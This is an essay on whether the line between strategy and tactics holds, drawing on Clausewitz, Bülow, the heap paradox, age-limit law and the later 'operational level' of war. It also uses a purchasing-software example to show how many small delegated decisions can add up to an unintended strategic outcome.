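# Strategy and tactics: whether the boundary between them is stable

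## The distinction, and what would make it stable

Strategy and tactics are terms, originally military, for two levels of decision. Strategy means deciding what to achieve overall and how to combine actions to achieve it. Tactics means deciding how to carry out a single action, or in war a single engagement, once its purpose is set. Businesses adopted both terms long ago, and people who delegate work to AI systems now use them too, usually to say which decisions they are keeping for themselves.

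In war, a military staff decides to defeat an enemy by blockading its ports instead of invading, and the captain of one ship decides how to stop a particular freighter. In business, the owners of a bakery decide to stop selling through supermarkets and open their own shops, while the manager of one shop decides what to put in the window. In software, a company decides to rebuild its accounting program to run in a web browser, and a programmer or an AI coding agent decides how to write the login page.

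Anyone who delegates needs a line of this sort. People with more decisions than they have time to make must hand some over, and they normally want to keep the ones that shape the rest. Subordinates need the line to know when to stop and ask. Without it, the delegator either hears about everything or gives away more than she meant to. *Politics, Strategy and Tactics*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, describes trouble at both senior and junior ranks. Senior commanders are tempted by modern communications to intervene in tactical decisions, a habit nicknamed the "strategic screwdriver". The "strategic corporal" is a junior soldier whose actions have strategic and even political consequences.

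### Candidate criteria

What makes a decision strategic? There are six main candidates:

- Purpose: a strategic decision settles what the separate actions are for, and a tactical one takes that as given.
- Scope: a strategic decision covers the whole war or organisation, and a tactical one covers a part.
- Time: a strategic decision looks further ahead, or takes longer to play out.
- Effect: a strategic decision has consequences big enough to change the overall outcome.
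- Commitment: a strategic decision is costly to reverse, and so binds later decisions.
- Assignment by rule: a strategic decision is whatever a rule keeps for a higher body.

All six criteria plausibly classify the naval blockade the same way, but they give different results in harder cases. *Just a Set of Labels?* (Dunn 1996), a short piece for an Australian Army newsletter, mentions B-52 bombers that fly from Guam to destroy particular systems in Iraq with cruise missiles, and calls this both a strategic and a tactical operation. Much of the puzzle goes away once the criterion is specified. By scope, the operation is one raid on a few targets. Its effect could be much larger, and by rule it is strategic if only the head of government may order it.

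Purpose, scope, time, effect and commitment are meant to be facts about the decision itself, which people can discover or get wrong, whereas assignment by rule is a fact about the organisation. The same purchase can be the board's business in one firm and a clerk's in another without either firm making a mistake. Scope, time, effect and commitment are also matters of degree, so on those criteria strategic decisions should shade gradually into tactical ones. Purpose is the most promising candidate for a difference in kind, because setting an aim and serving one look like different activities, however big or small the aim.

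### Three claims that people run together

Complaints that the distinction is unstable tend to mix three claims.

The mildest claim is that the line is blurred, so even a well-informed person could not say which side some decisions fall on. A stronger claim is that strategic and tactical decisions differ only in degree, with strategic ones having more of something, such as scope, duration or money. The third claim is that nobody can keep to the line in practice, because whatever the rule, people and systems will end up making decisions that belong on the other side of it.

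These claims need different evidence. One unclear case is enough to show that the boundary is blurred. To show that strategy and tactics don't differ in kind, someone has to say what each activity is and find that they differ only in quantity. Finding out whether people can keep to a line between them requires watching what people do when they have one to follow.

Dunn moves from the first claim most of the way to the second. He begins with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who treated fighting an engagement and coordinating engagements as completely different activities. Dunn argues that this made sense in Clausewitz's time, because weapons were short-ranged, a commander controlled roughly what he could see, and the battlefield was small and bounded. Railways, the telegraph, better artillery and aircraft then enlarged the battlefield, and by the First World War it was hundreds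 of miles of trenches, which armies fought over for four years. Dunn expected global weapons and satellite communications to blur the levels further, until "we might not be able to clearly distinguish between levels of war at all". He concludes that the levels are only a useful teaching tool.

His history is good evidence that the line between strategy and tactics blurs. It also suggests that the number of levels depends on circumstances. He points out that for Fiji, the "operational" level that modern doctrine inserts between strategy and tactics can only be hypothetical. But his history does not refute Clausewitz's main point. A commander with a satellite link who plans a campaign in the morning and directs a single air strike in the afternoon is still doing two different things.

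*Politics, Strategy and Tactics* instead blames poor definitions for what Australian doctrine calls the "blurred" levels of war. It argues that the blurring is avoidable if each level is given its own function, objectives and characteristics. This seems too hopeful. The article distinguishes the levels by whether a force is executing plans or is planning, synchronising and resourcing them at a higher level, and plenty of headquarters do some of each. Still, the article and Dunn both suggest that levels without clear edges may not be worth having. The article asks what purpose they serve if nobody can define them as discrete.

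### What the heap paradox shows

Philosophers have a standard case for testing that worry. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Each step looks harmless, but repeating it leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap.

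The puzzle is about 2,400 years old and is called the sorites, from the Greek for heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it needs an ordered series of cases, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the cases at one end and false of those at the other. Decisions easily meet these conditions. An order for ten boxes of screws is not strategic, and adding ten more boxes could hardly make it so. Repeat this step often enough, and a contract to buy every screw the factory will need for twenty years from a single maker is not strategic either. The same argument in reverse makes every order for screws strategic, and so a matter for the board.

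Most theorists of vagueness think the argument has a defect that can be found, partly because people use words like "heap" and "old" all day without reaching absurd conclusions. They disagree about where the defect is. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary, so one of the steps is false, but nobody can know which. Supervaluationists say that speakers never settled the word's meaning that finely. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "A million grains make a heap" is therefore true, while sentences about borderline piles are neither true nor false. The most drastic response is to accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing.

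Only the drastic response would require giving up the distinction between strategy and tactics, and it would also require giving up "tall", "bald" and "blue", so it is not a special objection to strategy. On the other views, some decisions are clearly strategic, some are clearly tactical, and some fall in between, where people will argue or guess.

The heap example alone does not show that a blurred boundary can separate different kinds of thing, because a heap differs from a few scattered grains largely in quantity. A tadpole and a frog are a better example. There is no particular minute when a tadpole becomes a frog, yet the two differ in kind, because the frog has legs and lungs where the tadpole had a tail and gills. But a blurred boundary can also separate things that differ only in degree, such as short and tall people. So unclear cases between strategy and tactics, however many, do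 not show whether the two differ in kind or in degree.

### Holding a line across a continuum

If the difference between strategy and tactics is one of degree, any line between them may seem arbitrary and unlikely to last. Lawmakers have long faced this problem with age limits.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a state may execute someone for a murder he committed at 17. Missouri argued that a blanket rule was arbitrary and that juries should weigh each offender's youth. The majority conceded that the qualities that distinguish juveniles from adults do not disappear on an eighteenth birthday, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. It still concluded that "a line must be drawn", and drew it at 18.

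The Court's main reason for a fixed line applies well beyond criminal law. Even expert psychologists find it hard to tell passing immaturity from the rare case of irreparable corruption, and the majority thought the brutality of a particular crime was too likely to overwhelm a jury's judgement about youth. A fixed line gets some cases wrong, but case-by-case judgement can get more wrong, and in a predictable direction. Four justices had endorsed an earlier line at 16 in 1988, and the Court noted that nobody had since challenged the bar on executing offenders younger than that. The line stayed at 16 until the Court moved it in an open decision.

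Drinking ages are a harder test, since millions of people want to drink before they are allowed to and usually nobody is watching. Carpenter and Dobkin compared Americans just below the minimum drinking age of 21 with those just above it. The number of recent drinking days jumped by 21 percent at age 21. Nothing in the body changes that abruptly on a birthday, so the jump is good evidence that the rule alters behaviour.

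People also drink before they reach the legal age. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* (Keyes, Brady and Li, 2015) examined toxicology results for 7,191 drivers aged 16 to 25 who died within an hour of a crash. Reaching 21 was associated with a 14 percent higher risk of alcohol use. But 35.6 percent of the 20-year-olds tested positive for alcohol alone, and the rise from age 19 to 20 was slightly larger than the rise from 20 to 21. Drivers who die in crashes are an unusual group and probably drink more than others their age, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the law works on everyone else. They do show that many people can be on the wrong side of a perfectly sharp line.

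Courts can check an offender's date of birth before an execution, but no court checks the age of someone drinking a beer at a party. How well a line holds seems to depend much more on who checks and how often than on whether the underlying quantity is continuous. Delegators face a further difficulty, because they can't look up how strategic a decision is the way they can look up someone's age. A firm that wants a sharp rule has to pick something it can measure, such as the sum of money or the length of the contract, and hope that this tracks what it cares about.

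### Large consequences and strategic decisions

The strategic corporal is often cited as proof that the strategic and tactical levels have merged. After Israeli shelling accidentally killed refugees in Lebanon in 1996, an Australian general, John Sanderson, said this was not the first case of "a single tactical incident having massive strategic repercussions". Dunn quotes him as evidence that the boundary is blurring.

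The remark is better evidence for separating what people decide from the effects that follow. The deaths were an accident, so no one chose them as a way of changing the war. We can say that a tactical action had an enormous strategic effect only because "tactical" there describes what somebody was deciding and "strategic" describes what happened afterwards. Conversely, a staff may spend a year planning for a war that never comes, making strategic decisions that have almost no effect.

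Someone who favours the effect criterion can reply that the corporal's decision was strategic after all. But the actual effect is known only later, so it can't help a person decide in advance what to delegate. The criterion would have to refer to effects that somebody could have foreseen, and whether a decision counted as strategic would then depend heavily on who was in a position to foresee them.

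### The purchasing case

A firm buys the same component from two suppliers for its factory. It gives its purchasing software one instruction, to keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost. One supplier is slightly cheaper, so the software moves orders to it over time. Each shift is small, and the software has authority to place every order. Eventually the other supplier has too little work to keep its production line open and closes it, which leaves the firm dependent on one supplier without anyone having decided that it should be.

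If a manager had proposed dropping the second supplier in a single step, most boards would have wanted to discuss it, because the change affects the whole factory, lasts for years and is expensive to undo. None of that is true of any single order. The case resembles the paradox of the heap, except that the supplier closes its line on a definite day. That happens at another company, so the software may have no data on it.

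A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, because the software could have stayed within it every time and the firm would still have lost its second source. In under-age drinking people break the rule, but this limit would have protected the wrong thing even when followed.

The case is also harder to classify than the shelling in Lebanon. It may be another large consequence without any strategic decision, since neither a person nor the software ever compared having two suppliers with having one. Or the software may have made a strategic decision gradually, over many orders. Or whoever wrote "lowest cost" and gave no value to having a second supplier may have made the decision at the start, while believing that he was handing over only tactics. If the last reading is right, the firm should examine its instructions more closely. If the software decided gradually, somebody needs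 to watch the running total of the orders, because approving them one at a time is not enough.

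## Strategy and tactics defined by purpose

The word "strategy" entered modern military writing in 1771, when a French officer translated a Byzantine treatise on war. Freedman (2017) suggests in *The Meaning of Strategy, Part I* that it spread quickly partly because the higher part of a general's work had lacked a name. Writers disagreed about where that higher part began. By 1804, when he was in his early twenties, Clausewitz held that tactics concerns how to fight a combat and strategy concerns what the combat is for. He kept this view, which applies the purpose criterion to war, for the rest of his life. He was arguing against another definition.

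### Bülow's line

Heinrich von Bülow, a former Prussian officer, wanted to base warfare on geometry. In a book of 1799 he considered calling an operation tactical if the enemy was its immediate object and strategic if the enemy was only its eventual aim. Then he thought of a general who feigns an attack by manoeuvring in full view of an opposing army. "Here we have Tactics, and no battle," he wrote. He therefore used distance instead of intention, calling movements strategic if they took place outside the enemy's sight (or, if the reader preferred, outside the range of his cannon) and tactical if they took place within it.

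Anyone with a telescope can apply this rule, which is an advantage. But it sets two boundaries, the limit of sight and the range of cannon. Freedman notes that armies at the time could see further than they could shoot, so a column that was visible but out of cannon range was tactical by the first boundary and strategic by the second.

The problem with the cannon test gets worse as guns improve. Suppose a corps marches past the enemy at a distance of eight kilometres to reach a bridge first. The march is strategic if the enemy's guns have a range of two kilometres, but the same march, ordered by the same general for the same reason, becomes tactical if their range is twenty. With the cruise missiles that Dunn mentions, most movements anywhere would be in range, and strategy would almost disappear because weapons had improved.

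Clausewitz attacked the definition in an anonymous review in 1805. According to Rapin's *Strategy as an Open Concept* (2025), his main point was that coming into the enemy's view changes neither the end of an operation nor its means. In the same year Bülow withdrew the definition and returned to the one based on objects and aims, which he had earlier thought too broad. He said only that he had reflected carefully, so nobody knows whether the review persuaded him.

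Other writers drew the line between planning and execution. Archduke Charles of Austria gave strategy to the supreme commander and tactics to every leader of troops who executed his designs. Antoine-Henri de Jomini, the Swiss writer who dominated military thinking in the first half of the nineteenth century, said that strategy decides where to act and "grand tactics" decides the manner of execution. He described strategy as war "upon the map". But planning and execution both occur at every rank. A lieutenant also plans before he acts and decides where to put his men, perhaps on a map. Jomini avoided some of this difficulty by tying strategy to the whole theatre of war and tactics to the day of battle, and he thought it futile to argue about the exact boundary.

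### Clausewitz's definition

Clausewitz, in *On War*, which appeared after his death in 1831, defines tactics as the use of military forces in combat, and strategy as the use of combats for the object of the war. He gets there in roughly five steps:

1. War is fighting, and everything else in it, from weapons to bread, takes effect only through fighting.
2. The fighting in a war is not one continuous act. It consists of separate combats, each complete in itself.
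3. Somebody has to arrange and conduct each combat, and somebody has to combine the combats to gain the object of the war.
4. People doing the first job use troops to win a fight. People doing the second use fights, including the ones they lose, to win a war.
5. These are therefore different activities, and not larger and smaller amounts of one activity.

Step 2 is an empirical claim about war. Clausewitz says that if a war were a single act, there would be no need to divide its conduct any further. In *What's in a Name?*, Stoker (2016) quotes an 1812 memorandum in which Clausewitz distinguishes two arts for the same reason, that a single battle no longer decides a war.

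The definition therefore needs a way to tell one combat from two. A combat extends in space as far as personal command reaches, and it lasts until its crisis has entirely passed. Suppose two brigades are fighting on either side of a hill. If one general directs both, they are in a single combat, and his decision to send a regiment from one side to the other is tactical. If each brigade fights under its own commander, out of the general's reach, there are two combats, and arranging for them to happen together was strategy. Fresh troops who arrive while the result is open join the existing combat, while troops who attack the exhausted winner the next morning start a new one.

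The reach of personal command depends on technology, just as the range of cannon does. A radio can turn two combats into one, and so turn a strategic decision into a tactical one. Clausewitz therefore doesn't avoid Bülow's problem completely, but he is in a much better position. Better enemy guns change only the label of the march to the bridge, whereas a radio changes the label by changing the activity, since the general can now move troops between two fights while both are undecided.

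His earlier writings help explain why he chose combat as the unit. In his 1810–1812 lectures on small-scale war, quoted by Stoker, he said he was defining strategy by its means instead of its purposes. A war can have endless possible purposes, but its means is always battle, and without battle the concept of war disappears. So although his definition uses purpose to separate strategy from tactics, combat keeps the definition fixed.

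### The marching column

Clausewitz's test case is a column of troops on the march. An order to march along a particular side of a river is strategic because it contains an intention to fight on that side if a fight becomes necessary. Leaving the valley road for the parallel heights, or splitting into several columns to make marching easier, is tactical because it affects how the troops will fight if they meet the enemy.

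So whether the march is strategic or tactical depends on which decision about it we mean. Decisions about where and when a battle may happen, and with what forces, are strategic, while decisions about the form of that battle are tactical. Clausewitz likewise treats a camp as strategic because it sets a place for a battle, and as tactical because its layout already contains the outline of one. Pitching the tents and building a road are neither, since they are not uses of armed force.

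The distinction between strategy and tactics does not depend on the size of the force. Splitting a column of thirty thousand men is as tactical as splitting a column of three hundred. In 1809 Clausewitz did divide tactics itself by size, into "elementary" tactics for basic units and "higher" tactics for army corps and whole armies, but he insisted that everything to do with combat was tactical. *On War* has no category of higher tactics. Rapin argues that the category became redundant once combat linked tactics to strategy.

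Clausewitz classifies marches by combat, although most end without a fight. He argues, in a draft printed with Book III of *On War*, that possible combats count as real ones because they have real results. If a detachment cuts off a fleeing enemy who then surrenders without a shot, he surrendered because he expected a fight. The same argument covers the feigned attack, the case that led Bülow to stop using intentions to separate strategy from tactics. A general who only pretends to attack must still form his troops for a fight that could break out, and how he forms them is tactical. His decision to threaten is strategic if he means to pin the enemy down while another army wins the campaign elsewhere.

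Including combats that never happen broadens the concept of combat, which makes it harder to tell where one combat stops and another begins. Rapin observes that *Gefecht*, the German word usually translated as combat or engagement, comes close in places to meaning warlike activity in general.

### Different activities with doubtful cases

Clausewitz concedes that some activities could equally count as strategic or tactical, such as taking up positions so extended that they resemble a chain of posts, or preparing to cross a river at several points. He says such cases occur wherever real things differ along a "gradually diminishing scale". Yet in the same chapter he calls strategy and tactics "essentially different activities".

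Both can be true, as with the tadpole and the frog. The doubt in his examples is about how many combats there are. If an army crosses a river at four points, dividing the troops among them is tactics if the crossings amount to one combat and strategy if they are four. An officer can be unsure which case applies and still know how tactics differs from strategy.

This defence works only if most fighting consists of fairly distinct engagements. On the Western Front of the First World War, it is hard to say when the crisis of a months-long battle had entirely passed, so doubtful cases made up a large part of the war. The definition still distinguishes strategy from tactics, but fewer decisions can be clearly classified as one or the other.

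Clausewitz's evidence for his distinction is uneven, and his appeal to common usage is weak. He says that common usage led him to the distinction and that everyone knows tolerably well which heading any given fact belongs under. But Rapin surveyed German military writing from 1777 to 1831 and found conflicting definitions throughout. August Rühle von Lilienstern, a Prussian officer and one of the abler of these writers, thought that soldiers and scholars would probably lose nothing if both words disappeared. Clausewitz himself had complained in 1804 that people's use of the terms fluctuated greatly.

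A better argument appears in the next chapter of *On War*, where Clausewitz explains why it is easier to make a theory of tactics than of strategy. Battle is a clash of physical weapons, so much of what matters in it is material. When a commander uses the result of a battle, he is mostly working on the enemy's will. A general might therefore know a great deal about winning battles and little about what to do with a victory. But Clausewitz knew that frightened soldiers have wills too, and he says that the difficulties increase with rank and are greatest for the commander-in-chief, which sounds more like a difference in degree. Step 4 is still the strongest support for a difference in kind, because the tactician works with troops and the strategist works with the results of fights.

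Even if strategy and tactics differ in kind, different people may not be able to do them separately. Strategic plans rest on guesses, some of which prove wrong, and many details can't be settled beforehand. Clausewitz therefore wants the strategist in the field with the army, changing the plan as the war goes on, and criticises the older custom of keeping strategy in the cabinet. Someone who wants to delegate tactics but keep strategy can use his definition to sort decisions, but she can't make all the strategic ones at the start and then leave.

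### Every end is also a means

A soldier picks a tree to shoot from so he can cover a path. His platoon covers the path to protect a bridge, the battalion needs the bridge to win the day's fight, and the army wants to win the fight to cut off the enemy's retreat. Cutting off the retreat should win the campaign, which should help win the war, and winning the war is supposed to produce a better peace. Each step between the tree and the peace is both an end and a means.

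If strategy means setting a purpose and tactics means serving it, a platoon commander is a strategist to his soldiers and a tactician to his battalion. Rühle concluded that nothing is tactical or strategic in itself, only in relation to something else. Two of his contemporaries went further. Heinrich Friedrich Rumpf held that a single skirmisher can act just as strategically within his own field as a general does in his, and Carl von Decker said that the skirmisher too must have a "strategic element". If they are right, "keep the strategy and delegate the tactics" only means keeping whatever is above the thing you delegate.

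Rapin knows of no text in which Clausewitz answers these writers, but a reply follows from Clausewitz's definition. Everyone in the chain up to the day's fight is arranging men, weapons and ground, while after that link the commander is using the fact that a fight was won, lost or threatened. The soldier choosing his tree is not combining combats, however cleverly he chooses. The change comes at the same link whether we count from the soldier or from the king.

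Clausewitz made the same point in 1804 when he wrote that combat is to strategy what hard cash is to trade on credit. Merchants can exchange bills for a long time, but the bills are worth something only because somebody can be made to pay. In the draft printed with *On War*, he calls provinces, towns and bridges "intermediate links" that matter for their effect on later fighting. On his account, even the capture of Paris in 1814 ended the war against Napoleon by making further resistance impossible. If the allies had then lost their superiority, he says, the capture would have lost its importance too.

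Some combats, however, are means to another combat, and Clausewitz encountered them in his lectures on small-scale war. A raid on an outpost the night before a battle uses one fight to help win another. The raid looks strategic if strategy is the "use of combats", but it does not directly serve the object of the war. Rapin reports that Clausewitz put small-scale war under higher tactics for this reason. In *On War*, by contrast, Clausewitz treats a popular uprising as a major means of strategic defence, even though its fighters should avoid battle with regular troops and wear away the edges of the invading army.

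A decision is strategic in Clausewitz's sense only if it uses combats for the object of the war, and there can be several steps between one fight and that object. Armies later placed the operational level among these steps. The upper boundary of strategy is less settled than the lower one, because Clausewitz thought that strategy at its highest point borders on politics or becomes one with it. That matters little for separating strategy from tactics. If combat is the fixed point, the relativity objection fails for most of war, though the raid before the battle remains hard to classify.

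### Where nothing plays the part of combat

It is much harder to find a fixed unit like the combat in a business. The bakery that left the supermarkets to open its own shops could treat a single sale as the equivalent of a combat, especially as Clausewitz compared combat to cash payment. A manager who changes the shop window is trying to influence many of the bakery's thousands of weekly sales together, so the window display would then be strategy. The bakery could also take one shop's trade over a year as the unit, which would make the display tactical, along with nearly everything else the manager does. Both units are reasonable, and the bread trade gives no reason to prefer one.

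Some civilian work does divide into natural units. A football club plays separate matches in a season, and a campaign group may bring a series of court cases to get a law changed. Choosing which cases to bring is a different activity from questioning a witness. Each case ends in a judgment, which the group then uses much as Clausewitz's general uses a victory.

Software projects usually lack this. Teams divide the work into features, tasks and releases for their own convenience, and can divide it differently next month. A programmer who builds a login page is carrying out the company's plan, but she also decides what the page must do, gives parts of it to others, and may have to make a vague instruction precise. Rühle's view fits this case well, since the programmer's decisions are tactical relative to the product and strategic relative to the parts of the page.

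The case of the purchasing software that lost its firm a second supplier can also be classified in two ways, depending on the unit. If the unit is a single order, dividing orders between suppliers is strategy, because it combines units to reach the overall aim, and the firm handed over its strategy on the first day. If the unit is a year's supply for the factory, the software made only tactical decisions, and those alone lost the firm the supplier. Clausewitz rarely had to choose a unit, because in the wars he knew it was usually clear when a fight began and ended. A firm has to choose one itself before the instruction "you handle the tactics" has a definite meaning.

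## How the operational level was added between them

Fights that serve mainly to help win another fight, like a raid on an outpost before a battle, were a small part of the wars Clausewitz knew. Over the following century, armies became so large and spread out that much of their fighting served this purpose, and soldiers eventually gave the planning of such fights its own name, the operational level.

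### Why one battle stopped being enough

According to *The Fourth Level of War* (NDU Press, 2016), tactics could achieve strategic objectives directly for most of military history because whole armies met on one battlefield. By 1870 this was no longer true. Prussia and its allies captured the French emperor and an entire army at Sedan that September, but the war continued for almost five months because a new French government raised more armies.

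Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, had already learned to direct several armies at once. In 1866 he sent three into Bohemia by separate routes and had them converge on the Austrians at Königgrätz. Edwards's essay *Does the Operational Level Exist?*, in the *Australian Army Journal*, credits him with using railways, telegraphs and staff work to coordinate armies this way while leaving much to the commanders on the spot. In *The Nation in Arms* (1883), Colmar von der Goltz, a younger Prussian officer who had studied France's improvised armies, expected future wars between whole peoples to be long, since a nation could replace a beaten army.

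In the First World War the German army grew from 840,000 men to 3.8 million. No general could watch more than a tiny part of it, and a victory in one place might have no effect a hundred miles away. Commanders therefore divided campaigns into "operations", each made up of many fights.

### Soviet operational art

Soviet officers turned this practice into a theory between the world wars. Aleksandr Svechin, who is usually credited with the term "operational art", defined an operation in the 1920s as an uninterrupted effort by troops in one theatre towards an "intermediate goal", such as encircling part of the enemy's forces or capturing a line of ground. Owen (2012), in *The Operational Level Of War Does Not Exist*, repeats Svechin's best-known summary: tactics makes the steps, operations assemble them into leaps, and strategy points out the path.

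Suppose an army has to reach a river before winter. It fights forty engagements on the way and then halts to bring up fuel and shells. By Svechin's definition, all forty belong to one operation, which ends with the halt. Neither the engagements nor reaching the river wins the war. The engagements matter because they get the army to the river, which it needs as the starting point for its next operation.

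Vladimir Triandafillov gave a different reason for a third category. In 1929 he argued that mechanised forces made operations too vast for tactics and too detailed for strategy. His test concerns size and workload, whereas Svechin's concerns purpose, so the two can give different results. A few hundred men pursuing an intermediate goal would be operational only by Svechin's test, and half a million men fighting a single battle only by Triandafillov's.

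Mikhail Tukhachevsky worked on how to design campaigns that combined several battles. Georgii Isserson, writing in 1936, contributed the idea of continuous operations in depth, in which an army would attack the whole depth of the enemy's defence and keep going, rather than pause after breaking each line. He also warned against assuming that enough tactical victories would add up to success. He thought that wars fought without operational art become "tacticised" and indecisive.

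The Red Army was slow to put its theorists' ideas into practice. It suffered badly against Finland in 1939–1940 and in the first months of the German invasion, and according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Soviet operational art matured only through trial and error later in the war. Soviet theory was also less rigid than its Western successors. Edwards notes that Soviet writers expected operational art to occur wherever conditions demanded it and did not tie it to a fixed level of command.

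### The concept enters English

In 1980, the American defence analyst Edward Luttwak brought the idea into the U.S. debate with his article "The Operational Level of War". He observed that the Western Allies in the Second World War had coordinated large operations without a distinct headquarters for the purpose. Their command structures went straight from theatre strategy to tactical execution. The U.S. Army had reason to consider the idea, because it had lost in Vietnam and expected to face larger Warsaw Pact forces in Europe.

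In 1982 the Army put three levels of war into its main manual, *FM 100-5*. The manual defined the operational level as the use of available military resources to attain strategic goals within a theatre, and "most simply" as the "theory of larger unit operations". This level included planning campaigns, which the manual defined as sustained operations to defeat an enemy force in a given space and time through simultaneous and successive battles. The definition of the operational level therefore combines Svechin's criterion, what the forces are for, with Triandafillov's, how big they are. But according to the manual, the operational and tactical levels "are not clearly separable" at corps and division, formations of perhaps ten thousand to a hundred thousand soldiers.

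The 1986 edition introduced the term "operational art", meaning the use of forces to attain strategic goals in a theatre through the design, organisation and conduct of campaigns and major operations. The change from "level" to "art" shifted the emphasis from a place in a hierarchy to an activity, and the edition stated that "no particular echelon of command is solely or uniquely concerned with operational art". Jablonsky (1987), in *Strategy and the Operational Level of War*, thought this a sensible compromise between airtight and vague definitions. He agreed that there was no hard rule about ranks. In the Falklands war of 1982, for example, the British task force commander took his strategic guidance directly from London.

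### Three meanings of "level"

People use "level" in at least three ways. It can mean a rank of headquarters, so that whatever a brigade does is tactical and whatever a theatre command does is operational. It can mean the scale at which someone analyses events. Or it can mean a kind of activity, such as fighting a battle or arranging several battles to reach an intermediate goal.

Suppose the land commander in a theatre orders a brigade to seize a bridge so that two divisions can cross and get behind an enemy army. If the levels of war are levels of command, the seizure is tactical whatever its purpose, because a brigade carries it out. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the successor to *FM 100-5*, describes engagements as typically fought by brigades and smaller units, and associates the operational level with theatre commands and joint task forces.

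Harvey prefers the second meaning in *The Levels of War as Levels of Analysis* (2021). He teaches at the U.S. Army's staff college, where he finds that students struggle to tell the levels apart, and he borrows a solution from political science. A scholar can study the origins of the First World War through the Kaiser's personality or the system of alliances, and should choose one before starting. Similarly, a historian can study a river crossing at any of the three levels, because the crossing has no level of its own. How the brigade got its companies across is a tactical question, how the crossing affected the campaign is an operational one, and whether it helped persuade the enemy's government to negotiate is a strategic one.

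If levels are activities, the land commander's choice of this bridge as the next step in the campaign is an operational decision, and the brigade commander's plan for taking it is a tactical one.

In another version of the story, the brigade loses radio contact and finds that the bridge has collapsed. Its commander takes another bridge twenty kilometres to the north, which puts both divisions on a different road.

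| Meaning of "level" | The brigade takes the assigned bridge | The brigade commander picks another bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of headquarters | Tactical | Tactical |
| Way of analysing events | Any level, depending on the question | Any level, depending on the question |
| Kind of activity | Choosing the bridge is operational and taking it is tactical | The same, but the brigade commander now does both |

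The right-hand column matters most to anyone who delegates, because you can't tell from a person's rank what level of decision he is making. A land commander who thinks of levels as ranks may believe that he has handed over only tactics because he gave the job to a brigade, when the brigade commander has redirected the campaign without exceeding his rank. The brigade commander may well have been right to do so, and armies often want officers to show this kind of initiative.

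Soldiers also mix the meanings within a single sentence. The Marine Corps Association's *The Operational Art* defines special operations as "tactical actions that in and of themselves have direct operational or strategic significance". "Tactical" describes the activity and "strategic" its effect, as in the Australian general's remark about Lebanon.

Harvey's solution has a similar difficulty. His main example is VII Corps, an American formation in the Gulf War of 1991, which he says was functioning at the tactical level because it was planning and executing battles. This uses the third meaning, since it describes what the corps was doing. Under the second meaning, one could equally well study the corps at the operational level. Harvey is right that a large formation can do tactical work. But his students would still have to decide, before they began, which actions belong in a strategic analysis,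 and for that he refers them back to the doctrinal definitions that confused them.

### Levels in current doctrine

The U.S. Army now recognises four levels, because its 2022 manual divides the strategic level into a national one, where the government sets policy goals, and a theatre one, where regional commanders pursue them. The manual describes the levels as "conceptual, without finite limits or boundaries", but adds that they "correlate to specific activities and responsibilities". It also notes that some commanders act at more than one level. Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, reported that the Army replaced this edition in March 2025.

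American joint doctrine, which covers all the services, takes a similar view. Harvey quotes the 2017 edition of its senior publication, *JP 1*, which recognises three levels with "no finite limits or boundaries" between them. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-0*, on joint operations, warns against inferring the level from the rank of the headquarters or the size of the unit. These often correspond to a particular level, but the level depends on the nature of the "task, mission, or objective".

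So joint doctrine officially classifies by purpose, which is close to the third meaning, but its definition of the operational level is partly circular. The U.S. Army, using wording from *JP 3-0*, defines it as the level of campaigns and operations that achieve "operational objectives" in support of strategic ones. This doesn't help an officer who is unsure whether the bridge is an operational objective or a tactical one.

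British doctrine follows NATO in using three levels, with the planning of campaigns and major operations in the middle. In 1996 Britain created the Permanent Joint Headquarters to plan and run overseas operations, which gave the operational level its own institution. The level therefore exists as a level of command, but having a separate headquarters can't establish that its work differs in kind from strategy or tactics.

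### Whether the level exists

Owen thinks it does not. He keeps Clausewitz's two definitions, and argues that Svechin put a needless link between strategy and tactics, which were already connected. His case has three main parts:

- Svechin's operations aim to destroy or encircle part of the enemy's forces. Battles have always aimed at this, so operations are tactics.
- Encirclement does not belong to any particular rank. A platoon can encircle an enemy section just as an army group can encircle an army.
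- Steps and leaps are degrees of the same activity, while pointing out the path is something else. Svechin's own metaphor therefore supports two categories.

The platoon example is a good argument against defining the operational level by a type of manoeuvre. It also weakens Triandafillov's argument from size, if it rests on size alone. Some historians think the German army won its early victories in the Second World War by scaling up its tactics. The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* contrasts this view with the view that the Germans deliberately built an operational theory. If the first view is right, an army can fight on an enormous scale without a separate operational way of thinking.

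Owen is less convincing about planning several battles in sequence. He assigns this to tactics, arguing that each victory should be exploited to prepare the next. But such planning, like Clausewitz's raid on a larger scale, fits neither of the two definitions he keeps. Using one battle to prepare another is not the conduct of either battle, and it serves the war only indirectly.

The German offensive of March 1918, which Owen uses as evidence, shows the problem. The attacking infantry broke through and then outran its guns and supplies. Owen rightly counts this as bad tactics, but he adds that the Germans never clearly defined what the tactics were supposed to achieve in the campaign. Better artillery drill would not have supplied that aim. Someone had to decide which places the breakthrough should reach and why, and Svechin's term describes that decision. It could also be called low-level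 strategy, but calling it tactics hides the fact that nobody made it.

B. A. Friedman takes an intermediate position in *On Operations* (2021). Edwards reports that Friedman regards operational art as a discipline for staffs, who do the planning that large forces need, but denies that it forms a level. Friedman calls the operational level a myth and suggests that Soviet officers promoted it because it let them plan campaigns without challenging Lenin's political primacy. That may explain why they wanted a separate word, but the work it described could still have been necessary.

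Defenders of the operational level argue first from scale. A force with dozens of divisions needs somebody to decide which of them gets the fuel, and the politicians can't do that while also running the war. Coalitions add a second reason, because the governments that set the aims and the troops that fight may belong to different countries. Jablonsky says a coalition commander receives directives that are unclear because they reflect the allies' conflicting situations. His example is the reception of the Army's new doctrine in the 1980s. West Germans worried that it implied offensive ground operations, while the reaction in South Korea was extremely positive. An American officer planning a counter-attack therefore faced quite different political limits in the two countries, and he couldn't learn how to work within them from a national strategy written in Washington or from a battalion's training.

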